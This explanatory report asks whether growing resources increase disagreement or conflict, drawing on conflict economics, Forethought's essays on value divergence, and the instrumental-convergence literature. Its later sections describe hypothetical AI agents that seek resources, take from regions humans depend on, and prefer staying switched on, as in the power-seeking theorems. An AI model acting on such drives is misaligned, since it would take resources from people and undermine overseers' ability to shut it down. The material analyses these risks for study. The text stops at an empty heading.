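# Do growing resources increase or reduce disagreement and conflict among agents with different values?

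## Disagreement, conflict and resources: what is being asked

When a society's resources grow, its members may find more to quarrel about or less. Several fields study this question. Economists who study conflict build on Vilfredo Pareto's 1906 distinction between effort that produces goods and effort that takes goods others have produced. Political scientists count wars and look for what preceded them. Philosophers ask whether people who agree on the value of health and income would still agree once everyone had plenty of both. All of them deal with agents, meaning anything that has aims and acts on them, from a single person to a state.

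Suppose two groups, the Pilgrims and the Foresters, live in one valley and share one treasury. Both need more clinics and roads, but the treasury holds only ten coins, about the price of one clinic. If it held a thousand, each group could have all the clinics and roads it could use, with most of the money left over. The Pilgrims would spend the surplus covering the valley's only hill with shrines, while the Foresters would spend it clearing the hill of buildings and letting the trees grow back, so no plan for the hill would satisfy both.

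There are three competing claims about such cases. The first is that abundance exposes disagreements that scarcity hides, because people who agree on basic needs may disagree about what they want once those needs are met. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, contains a version of this claim. The second is that agents with almost any goal want more resources to pursue it, so their demands conflict however much there is. The third, the theme of Eric Drexler's essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, is that a much larger total gives the parties less reason to fight over resources.

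These claims are harder to set against each other than they look, since "disagreement", "conflict" and "resources" each cover several things.

### Aims, stakes, fighting and spending

Disagreement is a difference over which outcomes are best, whether or not anyone acts on it. The Pilgrims and the Foresters disagree about the hill even when nobody mentions it. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish project that counts the world's wars, uses a narrower concept, the incompatibility. According to UCDP's *Frequently Asked Questions*, this is a disagreement in which the same resources cannot meet both sides' demands at the same time. A second hill might end the incompatibility in the valley even if the two groups still disagree just as much about what hills are for. UCDP adds that an unlimited supply of a resource could satisfy all parties for all time. That holds if the Foresters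 want a wild hill of their own, but not if they want every hill to be free of shrines.

How far aims differ is one thing, and how much each side loses when the other decides is another. The second quantity is the stake. Esteban, Mayoral and Ray (2012), in *Ethnicity and Conflict*, give it an exact form. Write *u<sub>ii</sub>* for what a member of group *i* gets when her own group sets policy, and *u<sub>ij</sub>* for what she gets when group *j* does. The loss is then

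*d<sub>ij</sub>* = *u<sub>ii</sub>* − *u<sub>ij</sub>*.

If a Pilgrim rates her own plan for the valley at 10 and the Foresters' plan at 2, she stands to lose 8. Esteban and colleagues also separate two kinds of prize. A "public" prize, such as a state religion or a ban on a language, is worth the same to each winner however many winners there are, and the loser cares a great deal about who won. A "private" prize, such as loot or a subsidy, is divided among the winners, so each gets less when there are more of them, and the loser is equally badly off whoever wins. The hill is a public prize, and the coins in the treasury are a private one if the winners can pocket them.

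In their model the groups spend time, money and risk to raise their chances of winning, and the amount spent per person, *C*, comes out approximately as

*C* ≈ (*π* + *μ*) · *α* · [*λP* + (1 − *λ*)*F*].

Here *π* is the money value that people put on the public prize, and *μ* is the value per head of the private one. *λ* is the public share of the whole, and *α* is the weight that individuals give to their group's interest in addition to their own. *F*, the fractionalisation index, is the chance that two people picked at random belong to different groups. *P* is an index of polarisation, built from group sizes and the losses *d<sub>ij</sub>*, and it peaks when a society consists of two large and distant blocs. The distance between the groups' aims enters the formula through *P*, while the value of the prizes enters separately through *π* and *μ*. If the value of both prizes doubles, spending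 on conflict doubles too, even though nobody's values have changed. The formula does not specify whether *π* and *μ* rise when a society gets richer, and much of the dispute between the three claims is about that question.

Whether open conflict breaks out is a separate question. *Linking Conflict to Inequality and Polarization* (Esteban and Ray 2011) uses a closely related model in which groups contest a public budget, part of it divisible money and part of it public goods whose mix the winner chooses. It assumes that society is in conflict throughout and explicitly does not explain how conflict starts. *Polarization, Fractionalization and Conflict* (Esteban and Ray 2008) models the start, with a group rebelling only if it expects to do better by fighting than under the existing political arrangement. Groups in a highly polarised society know that a fight would be ruinous, so they accept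 a wide range of unsatisfying arrangements to avoid one. The model therefore predicts that open conflict will be rare but very severe in such a society, and more frequent but milder in a society of many small groups. If this holds outside the model, the same country could rank low for conflict by number of wars and high by their intensity, or the reverse.

Hostility without war is also common outside models. In *Why We Fight*, Blattman argues that enemies prefer to loathe each other in peace. He gives the example of India accidentally launching a cruise missile at Pakistan two weeks into Russia's invasion of Ukraine, after which calm followed.

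Parties can also spend heavily on a conflict without any violence. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, define conflict as interaction in which parties choose costly inputs that work against one another. In ordinary production, inputs work together: a farmer's labour and her land both add to the harvest. In conflict one side's input cancels the other's. The simplest version of their model makes side A's chance of winning

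*q<sub>A</sub>* = *g<sub>A</sub>* / (*g<sub>A</sub>* + *g<sub>B</sub>*),

where *g<sub>A</sub>* and *g<sub>B</sub>* are what the two sides spend. If the Pilgrims and the Foresters put in one coin each, the odds are even. If the Pilgrims raise their spending to three, they win three times in four. Once the Foresters match them the odds are even again, and six coins have gone where two went before. The coins may have paid for guards, but lawyers or lobbyists would fit the equation just as well. Arming can also serve as a bargaining tool and a deterrent with no overt fighting at all, a point made in *Economics of Conflict*, an overview of the field.

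Athletes also work against one another, as do colleagues competing for the same promotion. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2011) excluded such cases from an earlier version of the definition, in *Economic Perspectives on Peace and Conflict*, because the effort benefits third parties (the spectators or the employer). This report uses "conflict" in a similar sense, to mean the costly use of force, threats or wasted effort to change who controls resources or what is done with them.

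That is far broader than what most war statistics record. UCDP defines an armed conflict as an incompatibility over government or territory in which two parties, at least one of them a state's government, use armed force that causes at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. It counted 59 such conflicts in 2023. This definition excludes an arms race that never leads to a battle and a lawsuit that uses up half an inheritance. Evidence that growth reduces or increases war is therefore only partial evidence about conflict.

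In the valley example, disagreement can rise while conflict falls. When the treasury holds ten coins, the two groups have the same priorities, except that each wants the clinic in its own village. They can afford only one clinic, and people will die in the village that goes without, so each side spends two of the ten coins on guards and advocates. When the treasury grows to a thousand coins, both villages get clinics and no longer need the guards. The groups then find that they disagree about the hill, and the plans they would choose have little in common. If neither would risk its clinic for the sake of the hill, they argue at council meetings but spend almost nothing on the conflict.

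The outcome could reverse if the Pilgrims believed that their salvation depended on the shrines. They might then feel they had more at stake over the hill than they ever did over the clinic, and the same growth in the treasury would raise both disagreement and conflict. We can't tell from this example which version is typical.

### What "growing resources" can mean

The treasury grew from ten coins to a thousand while the population stayed the same. Real growth is rarely this simple, and "growing resources" can mean at least four things.

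Growing resources can mean a larger total. Jones (2019) points out in *Paul Romer*, a review of that economist's work, that totals are easy to raise, since more autoworkers make more cars. The number of cars per autoworker need not change. If the valley's treasury and population both double, the total is larger but nobody is better off.

It can mean a larger amount per agent, which is usually what people have in mind when they call a society rich.

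Growing resources can mean a gain that everyone expects but nobody has yet received. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* is about this kind of growth. Its main case is a thousandfold expansion that the parties foresee and evaluate from their current position, in what amounts to a single decision. The essay explicitly distinguishes this from a long series of small steps. A country that grows by three per cent a year for a century gets richer without ever facing such a decision.

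Growing resources can also mean a windfall concentrated in one place, such as an oil field, a mine, or a sudden jump in the price of one export. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report Dube and Vargas's finding that in Colombia, increases in the price of oil raised conflict and increases in the price of coffee did not, though both count as growing resources. A claim about one of these four kinds of growth needs evidence about that kind, and much of the apparent disagreement in this literature comes from authors who have different kinds in mind.

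### Rival and non-rival goods

A resource is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, as with an hour of a surgeon's time or irrigation water. Jones contrasts such objects with ideas, which are non-rival because any number of people can use one, such as the Pythagorean theorem, at once without using it up. One of Romer's favourite examples is oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, salts, a few cheap minerals and a little sugar that saves children with diarrhoea from dying of dehydration. The salts in any one cup are rival, but once someone had found the recipe, it could save any number of children every year.

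The difference matters for growth because ideas can be reused when production expands. Building a second clinic with equivalent staff and equipment doubles output, and nobody has to discover the treatments again. Doubling the objects alone therefore doubles output, and improving the ideas as well more than doubles it. Jones concludes that output per person depends on the whole stock of ideas, which people do not have to divide among themselves as they divide land or machines.

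Two cautions apply. An idea that everyone could use may still be closed to most people, since a patent can restrict it. Non-rival also does not mean uncontested. In Esteban and Ray's budget model the public goods go to the whole population, whoever wins, and the groups fight all the same, because only one mix of public goods can exist. Every Forester can enjoy the same wild hill without using it up, and the hill still cannot be wild and covered in shrines. (Rank is a harder case, since only one family can be the richest in the valley.)

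### What an extra unit is worth

How hard an agent would fight for another coin depends on what the coin would do for it. Economists describe this with a utility curve, which shows how well an agent's values are served at each level of resources. Three shapes are common. The figures below are illustrative and can be compared only within a row.

| Shape of the curve | 1 coin | 2 coins | 1,000 coins | 2,000 coins |
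|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic: every doubling adds the same amount | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Satiable: a limited amount achieves almost everything (per cent of the maximum) | 50 | 67 | 99.90 | 99.95 |
| Linear: twice the resources are always worth twice as much | 1 | 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The logarithmic and satiable curves both have diminishing returns, so each further coin adds less than the one before. Compared with the step from 1 to 2 coins, the step from 1,000 to 2,000 is worth the same on the logarithmic curve, almost nothing on the satiable curve, and a thousand times as much on the linear curve. The desire for a working clinic is probably satiable. As an example of a linear value, Forethought describes someone who would value 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000.

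No single one of these curves describes everything a person values. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* uses the logarithmic curve, on which going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth the same as going from $100 million to $200 million, though it says in a note that most people would much rather double their present income than double an enormous windfall. A Pilgrim may have a satiable desire for clinics and a linear one for shrines, in which case we can infer little from her behaviour with ten coins about her behaviour with a thousand. The choice of curve can also be hidden in a model's assumptions. Esteban and Ray's budget model gives everyone a linear payoff from private money, so its results don't reflect diminishing returns to wealth.

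A situation is zero-sum if one party can gain only what another loses. Dividing a fixed treasury of ten coins is zero-sum in coins, because each extra coin for the Pilgrims is one fewer for the Foresters. It need not be zero-sum in utility. Suppose both groups have logarithmic utility curves and the split changes from five coins each to nine and one. The winner then gains utility equal to 0.85 of a doubling in coins, while the loser loses the equivalent of 2.3 doublings. Their interests are still directly opposed, even though the gain and loss in utility are unequal.

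A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Growth makes such changes possible. If the treasury rises from ten coins to fifteen, the groups can move from five each to eight and seven, and both gain. But which group gets the eighth coin, the Pilgrims or the Foresters, is still a zero-sum question. Pareto improvements can also happen without growth. Suppose each group pays two of its five coins for guards whose only use is to hold off the other group's guards, leaving each group with three. If the groups agreed to send the guards home, both would be better off with the same ten coins.

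## The case that abundance brings out disagreement

The Pilgrims and the Foresters wanted much the same things when their treasury held ten coins, but began to disagree about the hill once they had a thousand. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill make this argument at length in their essay for Forethought. They came to it by asking whether most people with power would, under reasonably good conditions, form an accurate view of what makes the future good and act on it. People with very different worldviews already agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this gives little reason for optimism about the future, because the agreement is mostly about means.

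### Agreement about means

Health and wealth are instrumental goods, which people want as means to other things. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasant experience, and preference-satisfaction theorists think it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Neither view treats physical health as good in itself, but supporters of both will vote for a new clinic because illness hurts and stops people from doing what they want.

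Forethought expects this agreement to weaken once people have about as much of the instrumental goods as they can use and turn to what they want for its own sake. Technology would add to the effect by letting them pursue those things much more precisely. A hedonist with modest resources can cure people's illnesses, but with vastly more she could redesign their lives. The most pleasant life might be one of undifferentiated bliss, in which the person has hardly any preferences left. According to the preference-satisfaction theory, further steps in that direction might make the life worse.

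Moorhouse and MacAskill also imagine two people who disagree about what ultimately matters, each listing the improvements they would make to the world in order of priority. Both lists might start with treating easily curable diseases, followed by ending extreme poverty. Further down, possibly very far from the world as it is, the lists stop matching. After that, pursuing a near-best future on one person's view rules out a near-best future on the other's.

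A difference between the lists isn't enough for this last step, since a second hill in the valley would keep both roads open. The lists also don't specify who gets the first items, such as which village gets the only clinic. So scarcity causes its own disputes, even among people with identical lists.

Some of today's agreement may be shallower than it looks. People who voice unusual moral views risk disapproval and find it harder to trade and cooperate with others, so they have a reason to conform, and outward conformity can turn into belief. The Mormon Church treated polygamy as a defining practice until the US federal government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 its president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Growth would bring suppressed differences back out only if it also eased the pressure to conform. It might, since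 a group that can supply all its own needs has less to lose from its neighbours' disapproval. But a richer government could also afford to enforce more conformity.

Values appear to have converged over the last few centuries, on slavery and democracy for instance, though the survey evidence is less clear. Forethought offers three explanations, none of which implies that the convergence will continue. Liberal values may have spread across the world in a single wave, and other values might have spread instead if the Second World War had ended differently. Liberal societies may do better in industrial economies, in which case the trend could end when human labour stops having economic value. Or globalisation may have made conformity advantageous, because it eases trade and lowers the risk of war.

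### Extreme options

Seven years earlier, the blogger Scott Alexander described a similar pattern in *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life* (2018). He argued that moral systems lead to similar judgments in common situations and dramatically different ones in extreme situations. The "tails" are the far ends of a statistical distribution. When two qualities tend to go together, but not perfectly, whoever has the most of one often doesn't have the most of the other.

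In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, Alexander compares moral systems to computer programs that learn a category from examples. On his account, the systems have all learned from the same everyday cases, so they give much the same answers about such cases. One person may base her idea of happiness entirely on quality of life and another may base his entirely on positive emotion, but ordinary conversation would seldom reveal the difference. Utilitarians and religious believers likewise agree about giving to charity and not robbing the poor. Alexander suggests that utilitarianism, taken to its limit, would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while the religious outlook would have everyone singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He compares this to the railway around San Francisco, where a passenger can take any train from Balboa Park to West Oakland, but the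 lines then end up on opposite sides of the map.

On this argument, more resources bring out disagreement by adding options. Suppose the valley can do nothing, mend the road or build a clinic. The Pilgrims rate these at 0, 4 and 6, and the Foresters rate them at 0, 4 and 5, so both choose the clinic. With a hundred times as much money, two more plans become possible. Covering the hill in shrines is worth 100 to the Pilgrims and 3 to the Foresters, and a wild hill is worth 2 to the Pilgrims and 100 to the Foresters. Each side's first choice is now the other's fourth out of five, although neither side's values have changed.

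The philosopher Joe Carlsmith extended this reasoning in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). He started from a worry, associated with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, that a very powerful AI with slightly wrong goals would produce a future of almost no worth. The argument is that two measures of value can agree closely over a limited range of possibilities but diverge over the far larger range that an agent searches when it optimises hard for one of them. The option that scores highest on that measure may then do no better on the other than a random arrangement of matter.

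Carlsmith asks why this should apply to machines and not to people. Yudkowsky's examples of ruined futures include one that replays a single perfect experience forever and one in which people live inside simulated experiences. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with such futures. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, have much in common with negative utilitarians, who care most about preventing suffering. But Carlsmith suggests that with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would aim for bliss and negative utilitarians for nothingness.

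Carlsmith says the argument is not airtight and that someone still has to explain when and why the correlation fails. He thinks many humans would do much better with the universe than the argument implies. But he also criticizes the opposite view, that people would converge if they thought for long enough, calling it a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

In his scenario, one agent rearranges all the matter and energy within reach to suit a single consistent set of values. Being rich is much less extreme. A family whose income rises a thousandfold has many more options, but it probably still wants many different things and doesn't have to push any one of them to the limit. The tails argument therefore requires both abundance and an agent determined to maximise.

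*Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* raises another objection, that positive emotion and meaning always conflict because the most meaningful life consists of constantly fighting immense adversities for an important goal. Each unit of meaning then requires giving up a unit of good feeling. If so, people who care about different parts of happiness would discover their disagreement even with very few resources. A strict one-for-one trade-off seems too strong, though, since curing a painful illness can give someone both a better mood and the strength to do something worthwhile.

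### Longer reflection

In the valley example, the groups' values stayed fixed while their options multiplied. But values can also change, and wealth gives people more time to think about them. Forethought points out that people have so far done very little moral reflection. With more reflection, people whose values are now similar may come to disagree widely. Two walkers who leave the same spot are still close together after ten metres, whatever their directions, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart.

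A note in Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series to which the essay belongs, puts this mathematically. Each person's moral view is a point on a plane, and reflection moves it by Brownian motion, the path of a particle that random knocks push about. If two views start together and move independently, the expected distance between them after time *t* is

*D*(*t*) = *c*√*t*,

where the constant *c* depends on how fast views move. This is √2 times the distance that either view can expect to be from the starting point. A hundred times as much reflection leaves the two people ten times as far apart.

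The walkers separate faster than this if they keep to straight lines. A hundred miles is about 16,000 times ten metres, so walking a hundred miles leaves them about 16,000 times as far apart as walking ten metres. If they wander randomly, the same increase in distance walked makes the expected gap only about 127 times as wide. The gap has no upper limit in either case, because nothing in the model draws people together. If good arguments drew everyone towards the same region of the plane, the gap would level off. The model leaves out any such pull, and the two sides disagree about whether one exists.

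Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, so they might expect careful thinkers to converge on those truths. Forethought agrees that shared beliefs are more likely if realism is right, but doubts that shared action would follow. The correct view might strike most people as alien. Some would then accept it without changing how they act, and others might prefer not to learn it, as people sometimes avoid hearing about their duty to give to charity.

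If there are no such truths, convergence depends on where people start and how they choose to reflect, including how much consistency matters to them, which arguments they count as persuasive, and how far from their present preferences they are willing to go. Even if two people both became classical utilitarians, they would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which kinds of brain or other physical structure produce it most efficiently, and which of a vast range of possible experiences are best. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare relying on shared human preferences for this agreement to expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. Carlsmith imagines utilitarians splitting into factions, one for "hedonium-1" and another for "hedonium-2", each with its own idea of perfect happiness and placing little value on the other's.

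How much small differences in values matter depends on how exacting people are. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether humanity will reach a future close to the best possible, and they believe very few possible futures are that good. Two utilitarians whose values differ only slightly would vote together on city budgets for decades, but a future that is nearly ideal to one of them can be worth almost nothing to the other.

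### How spending shifts with income

Disagreement can surface without deep reflection or exotic technology, because people spend their extra money on different things. A formula in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) shows how. Without a third term, which is tiny, a person's utility is

*U* = √*x* + 0.025*y*.

Here *x* is what she spends on her own basic needs, and *y* is what she spends on something whose returns never diminish. In the original, *y* pays for simulations of herself, but it could equally pay for a cause, such as shrines for a Pilgrim or wild land for a Forester.

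An extra dollar for needs adds about 1/(2√*x*) to her utility. After she has spent $100 on them, for example, the next dollar adds 0.05. A dollar for the cause adds 0.025 every time. She therefore spends on her needs until

1/(2√*x*) = 0.025,

which gives √*x* = 20 and *x* = 400. The first $400 goes to her needs and every later dollar goes to the cause.

| Income | Needs | Cause | Share for needs | Share for the cause |
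|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $400 | $0 | 100% | 0% |
| $500 | $400 | $100 | 80% | 20% |
| $40,000 | $400 | $39,600 | 1% | 99% |

If a Pilgrim and a Forester have the same needs, which cost $400 to meet, they buy the same things when they have $400 each. At $500 each, four-fifths of their spending still matches. At $40,000 each, only one per cent does, even though neither's values have changed.

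The formula can also be used to calculate how much each side loses when the other controls its money. Suppose a Forester takes over a Pilgrim's budget, pays for her needs and spends the rest on wild land, which is worth nothing to the Pilgrim. Her utility falls from 22.5 to 20 if her income is $500, a loss of 11 per cent, and from 1,010 to 20 if it is $40,000, a loss of 98 per cent. If each of them controls their own money, neither loses anything, even if they buy very different things.

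In this model, two people with different needs but the same cause spend their money more similarly as they get richer, because a growing share goes to whichever want has the slowest diminishing returns. Some people therefore expect the very rich to give most of their money to good causes, since selfish wants are easily satisfied. Forethought agrees that most resources would go to the wants with the slowest diminishing returns, but doubts that those wants must be generous or shared. People might collect galaxies, want more and more shrines to their own image, or insist on larger works of art than their rivals have.

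The model also fits poorly with how people spend money now. Forethought says that typical behaviour today matches a rival model, in which people spend a fixed fraction of their resources on each kind of good. Someone who spends 5 per cent on a cause would give $25 out of $500 and $2,000 out of $40,000. The Pilgrim and the Forester would then spend larger sums on different things as they grew richer, but 95 per cent of their budgets would match at both incomes. One way to derive these fixed fractions is to imagine a selfish part and a moral part of the same person bargaining over what she does.

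### What billionaires do with their money

Billionaires offer a rough test, since meeting their basic needs takes only a small part of their wealth. Forethought puts their total wealth at about $16 trillion and assumes it earns a real return of 5 per cent, or $800 billion a year. It estimates that they give around $50 billion a year, about 6 per cent of that income. If philanthropy were their linear want, that share would be very close to 100 per cent under the formula above. MacAskill, summarising the essay for an online forum, adds that billionaires give a barely larger fraction of their wealth than the middle class does.

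The figure is uncertain. According to notes in the Forethought series, people with more than $30 million gave an estimated $190 billion in 2022, and billionaires hold around a quarter of that group's wealth. If billionaires give the same proportion of their wealth as the rest of the group, their share is $40–50 billion. The choice of denominator matters even more. Billionaires probably reinvest most of their income, so the notes suggest that philanthropy may make up 20 to 50 per cent of what they spend, though their consumption is hard to estimate. The money they reinvest may or may not go to charity later.

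Moorhouse and MacAskill use the 6 per cent as weak evidence that wealth won't make people altruistic. It is also some evidence against the idea that abundance brings out disagreement. If billionaires haven't moved most of their income towards their causes, then opposing causes don't yet dominate their budgets either. But the figure isn't a clean test, because people can also act on their disagreements outside philanthropy. A billionaire who pays for a political campaign, or builds a company out of conviction, is spending on a vision of the world, but the figure doesn't include that spending.

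### Better knowledge and compatible aims

Growth might remove some disagreements while exposing others. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and a richer society can afford more of the research that could settle the matter. Forethought accepts that advanced AI advisers would leave people with far fewer factual mistakes and obvious errors of reasoning. But it argues that even people who make no mistakes can end up far apart if they began with different intuitions or reflect in different ways.

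Many people would also limit their reflection. Politicians choose advisers who broadly share their worldview and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is wrong. Someone buying a birthday present for her partner may suspect that countless years of ethical reflection would lead her to spend the money elsewhere, and still buy it.

The net effect depends on how much of today's disagreement is about facts, and Forethought does not estimate that share. Better evidence can also divide people who agree. A Pilgrim and a Forester might both support a new road because each expects it to help their own plan for the hill, and an accurate forecast will disappoint at least one of them.

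Even a lasting difference in aims may be harmless if both sides can have what they want. MacAskill gives the example of environmentalists who keep the Earth while utilitarians spread joy through distant galaxies. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes a person who only needs her own surroundings to be as she likes them and the rest of the universe to be free of anything she finds repugnant. Another person might want things that other people would give up little to provide, and get them through moral trade, an exchange that improves the world by each side's own values. Moorhouse thinks such hopes are weaker than they first appear but "not totally doomed". One difficulty is that as people get richer, they satisfy their easier wants and are left with the harder ones. A Pilgrim with $40,000 met all her needs with the first $400, and she values the next shrine as much as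 the last.

None of this predicts conflict. Forethought says that coercion or conflict can become more likely when groups express very different moral views, but it does not estimate how often this happens.

Readers of Carlsmith's essay debated a similar point in a comment thread that begins with *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*. One argued that if other people's different values were bad for us, ordinary population growth would be too, since every new person reduces our share of power. But more people also means more invention, specialisation and trade, which this reader thought would probably raise each person's income. Another answered that the worry was about Alice becoming dictator of the universe and filling the galaxies with something Bob can't stand, not about everyday life, in which the things Alice normally does don't tend to make Bob worse off. A third said that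 people could probably reach the same level of wealth eventually with slower population growth, and that those who cared about the far future would then keep a larger share of it.

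## The case that almost any goal calls for more resources

The Pilgrims and the Foresters could each do more of what they want with the hill if they had more coins. If each group had its own hill, the Pilgrims would build shrines on theirs and the Foresters would plant trees on theirs, but both would still want land, tools and workers from the same valley. They could compete for these even if neither group minded what the other did with its hill.

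This argument is best known from writing about AI. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Stephen Omohundro (2007) claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", including to protect themselves and to acquire resources. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. Arbital's article *Instrumental convergence* quotes his reasoning that every computation and physical action uses space, time, matter and energy, so an agent can pursue almost any goal better with more of them.

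The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the idea in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because these would raise their chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. According to Forethought, people with different worldviews agree on these instrumental goods today. Omohundro and Bostrom argue that wanting the same things can also make agents rivals.

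The thesis applies even to agents that aren't greedy. Arbital points out that almost everyone on an aeroplane has bought a ticket, though hardly anyone enjoys buying tickets. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips (a stock example in this literature) would gather metal as a means to that goal, not for its own sake. It would therefore have no reason to break up a working paperclip factory for scrap.

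### Modest goals

A paperclip maker wants more metal because it can make more paperclips with it, but even an agent with a modest goal can have a use for more resources. Arbital describes a machine that wants only to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible. Pressing the button takes almost no resources, but an earthquake or a passer-by might release it, so the machine builds a fortress around the button and stores energy for repairs. If the chance that the button stays down is already 0.999, the energy of one more star might raise it to 0.9999, and the machine has no other goal to use that energy for.

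So an agent with a satiable value can still never stop wanting resources, though its demand may be very weak. Suppose the Foresters only want to keep one small wood, and each guard they hire halves the chance of losing it. With ten guards that chance is 1 in 1,024, and with eleven, 1 in 2,048. If they have coins and no other use for them, they will hire the eleventh guard. But if they had to quarrel with the Pilgrims to get the coins, the quarrel would be worthwhile only if it added less than about a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing the wood.

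This restraint disappears if the Pilgrims are the danger and hire a guard whenever the other group does. Each new guard then only restores the old odds, as in the contest formula, and both groups keep hiring. An agent with linear values never has this restraint.

Arbital allows that an agent might take only what its task requires if it can finish the task in a limited region with limited effort and also prefers to avoid side effects. Arbital expects few goals to have both properties. Its test for a convergent strategy is to imagine all the short computer programs that could serve as an agent's goal and check whether at least 90 per cent of them seem to favour the strategy. Arbital acknowledges that the threshold is arbitrary, and nobody has done the count. Even a successful count would not show how many people and states are exceptions, because their goals don't come from a list of short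 programs.

### A place the agent does not care about

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) asked when an agent would leave alone a part of the world it does not value. They wanted to test the claim that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would ignore humanity.

The model divides the universe into separate regions. At each step, the agent splits its resources among them and takes one action in each. Some actions require resources and some produce them. The agent scores each region by its final state, adds up the scores, and always follows a plan with the highest possible total. It is indifferent to a region if it gives every state of that region the same score.

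The proofs rely on what they call a cheap lunch. This is a series of actions in one region that pays back whatever it borrows and produces something extra, as a solar panel eventually repays the energy that went into making it. If the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there fits alongside one of its best plans, then at least one best plan extracts resources from the region. If those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan extracts some. The same holds for an agent that does care about the region, provided that

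gain elsewhere > Δ*u*,

where Δ*u* is the difference between the highest and lowest scores that the agent could give the region.

Suppose the Pilgrims care about shrines but not about the marsh below the hill. They can build five shrines with what they have, or seven if they also dig the marsh for clay, so every best plan includes digging. If the difference between the best and worst possible states of the marsh mattered to them as much as one shrine, they would still dig, because they gain two. If it mattered as much as three shrines, the theorem would no longer determine whether they dig.

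Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the result with a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits. A bit can be 0, 1 or X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to get one unit of energy, which permanently turns the bit into an X. It can spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1, and it wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose there are two regions of three 0s each, and the agent cares about only one of them. If it uses only that region, it can burn one bit and flip another, for a score of 1. If it burns the other region first, it can flip all three bits and score 3.

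An agent that did care about the second region might still change it, by flipping its 0s to 1s or burning them for use somewhere it cared about more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that whatever the agent values, it will interfere with the region where humans live. This is slightly too strong even for their own example, since an agent that cares most about a region already full of 1s has no reason to touch it. But a powerful agent would want the humans' region exactly as they want it only through luck or careful design.

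The model assumes that the agent foresees the results of all its actions, and it treats other agents as part of the environment, with responses the agent can predict. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, also finds the result unsurprising. He says that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning, and that nobody should expect an agent that cares nothing for people to treat them well. In his view, the important question is whether agents that do care about people would still sacrifice them on a catastrophic scale. Moral philosophers have devised several ways to rule out such sacrifices, such as absolute limits on what one may do to bring about a better overall outcome.

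But ordinary groups can come into conflict without a catastrophe. If the Foresters collect birds' eggs in the marsh, the Pilgrims can start a fight by digging there, even if they wish no one harm.

### Keeping options open

A different proof starts from the value of having choices. In a simple example, an agent can end up switched off, in a workshop or in a garden. It first decides whether to switch off, and if it stays on, it can pick the workshop or the garden. It cares only about where it ends up. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three outcomes. Switching off is best in the two that give it a reward of 3, and staying on is best in the other four.

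Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a general version in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Suppose that relabelling the states would match everything the agent could do after one action with something it could do after a second. The second action may also lead to further futures that have no counterpart. Suppose too that the agent can reach each set of futures only through the corresponding action. Then, however much the agent discounts later rewards, at least as many ways of reshuffling the rewards make the second action optimal as make the first optimal. In this sense, "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

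They also give a measure of power. With *R*(*s*) for the reward in the agent's present state *s*, and *V*\*(*s*) for the total it could collect from there by acting perfectly,

Power(*s*) = [(1 − *γ*)/*γ*] · average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. The discount rate *γ* is between 0 and 1, and a higher rate means the agent cares more about the distant future. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit.

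Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A switched-off agent then has power 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can choose freely between two states has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With *n* states to choose from, an agent's power is *n*/(*n* + 1). Going from one option to two adds 0.17, but going from ten to eleven adds less than 0.01. So nearly every agent could prefer more options even if most care very little about gaining the next one.

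By contrast, suppose an agent values only one state out of a thousand. Its chance of having that state among its options rises in proportion to their number, so the five-hundredth option is worth as much to it as the fifth. The exacting values that Forethought describes, under which very few futures are close to ideal, are of this kind.

These results concern a single agent that acts perfectly in a world with a finite number of states. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a survey of the field, cites later work that extends the results to some agents that act imperfectly and some that learn their goals in training. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that agents will amass resources at other agents' expense if they care almost as much about the distant future as about the present.

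The move that gives an agent more power isn't always the best one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a small map on which going north gives an agent power of 3/4 and going north-east gives it 2/3. Yet if the rewards are random, north-east is the best move two-thirds of the time.

### Would agents actually seek power?

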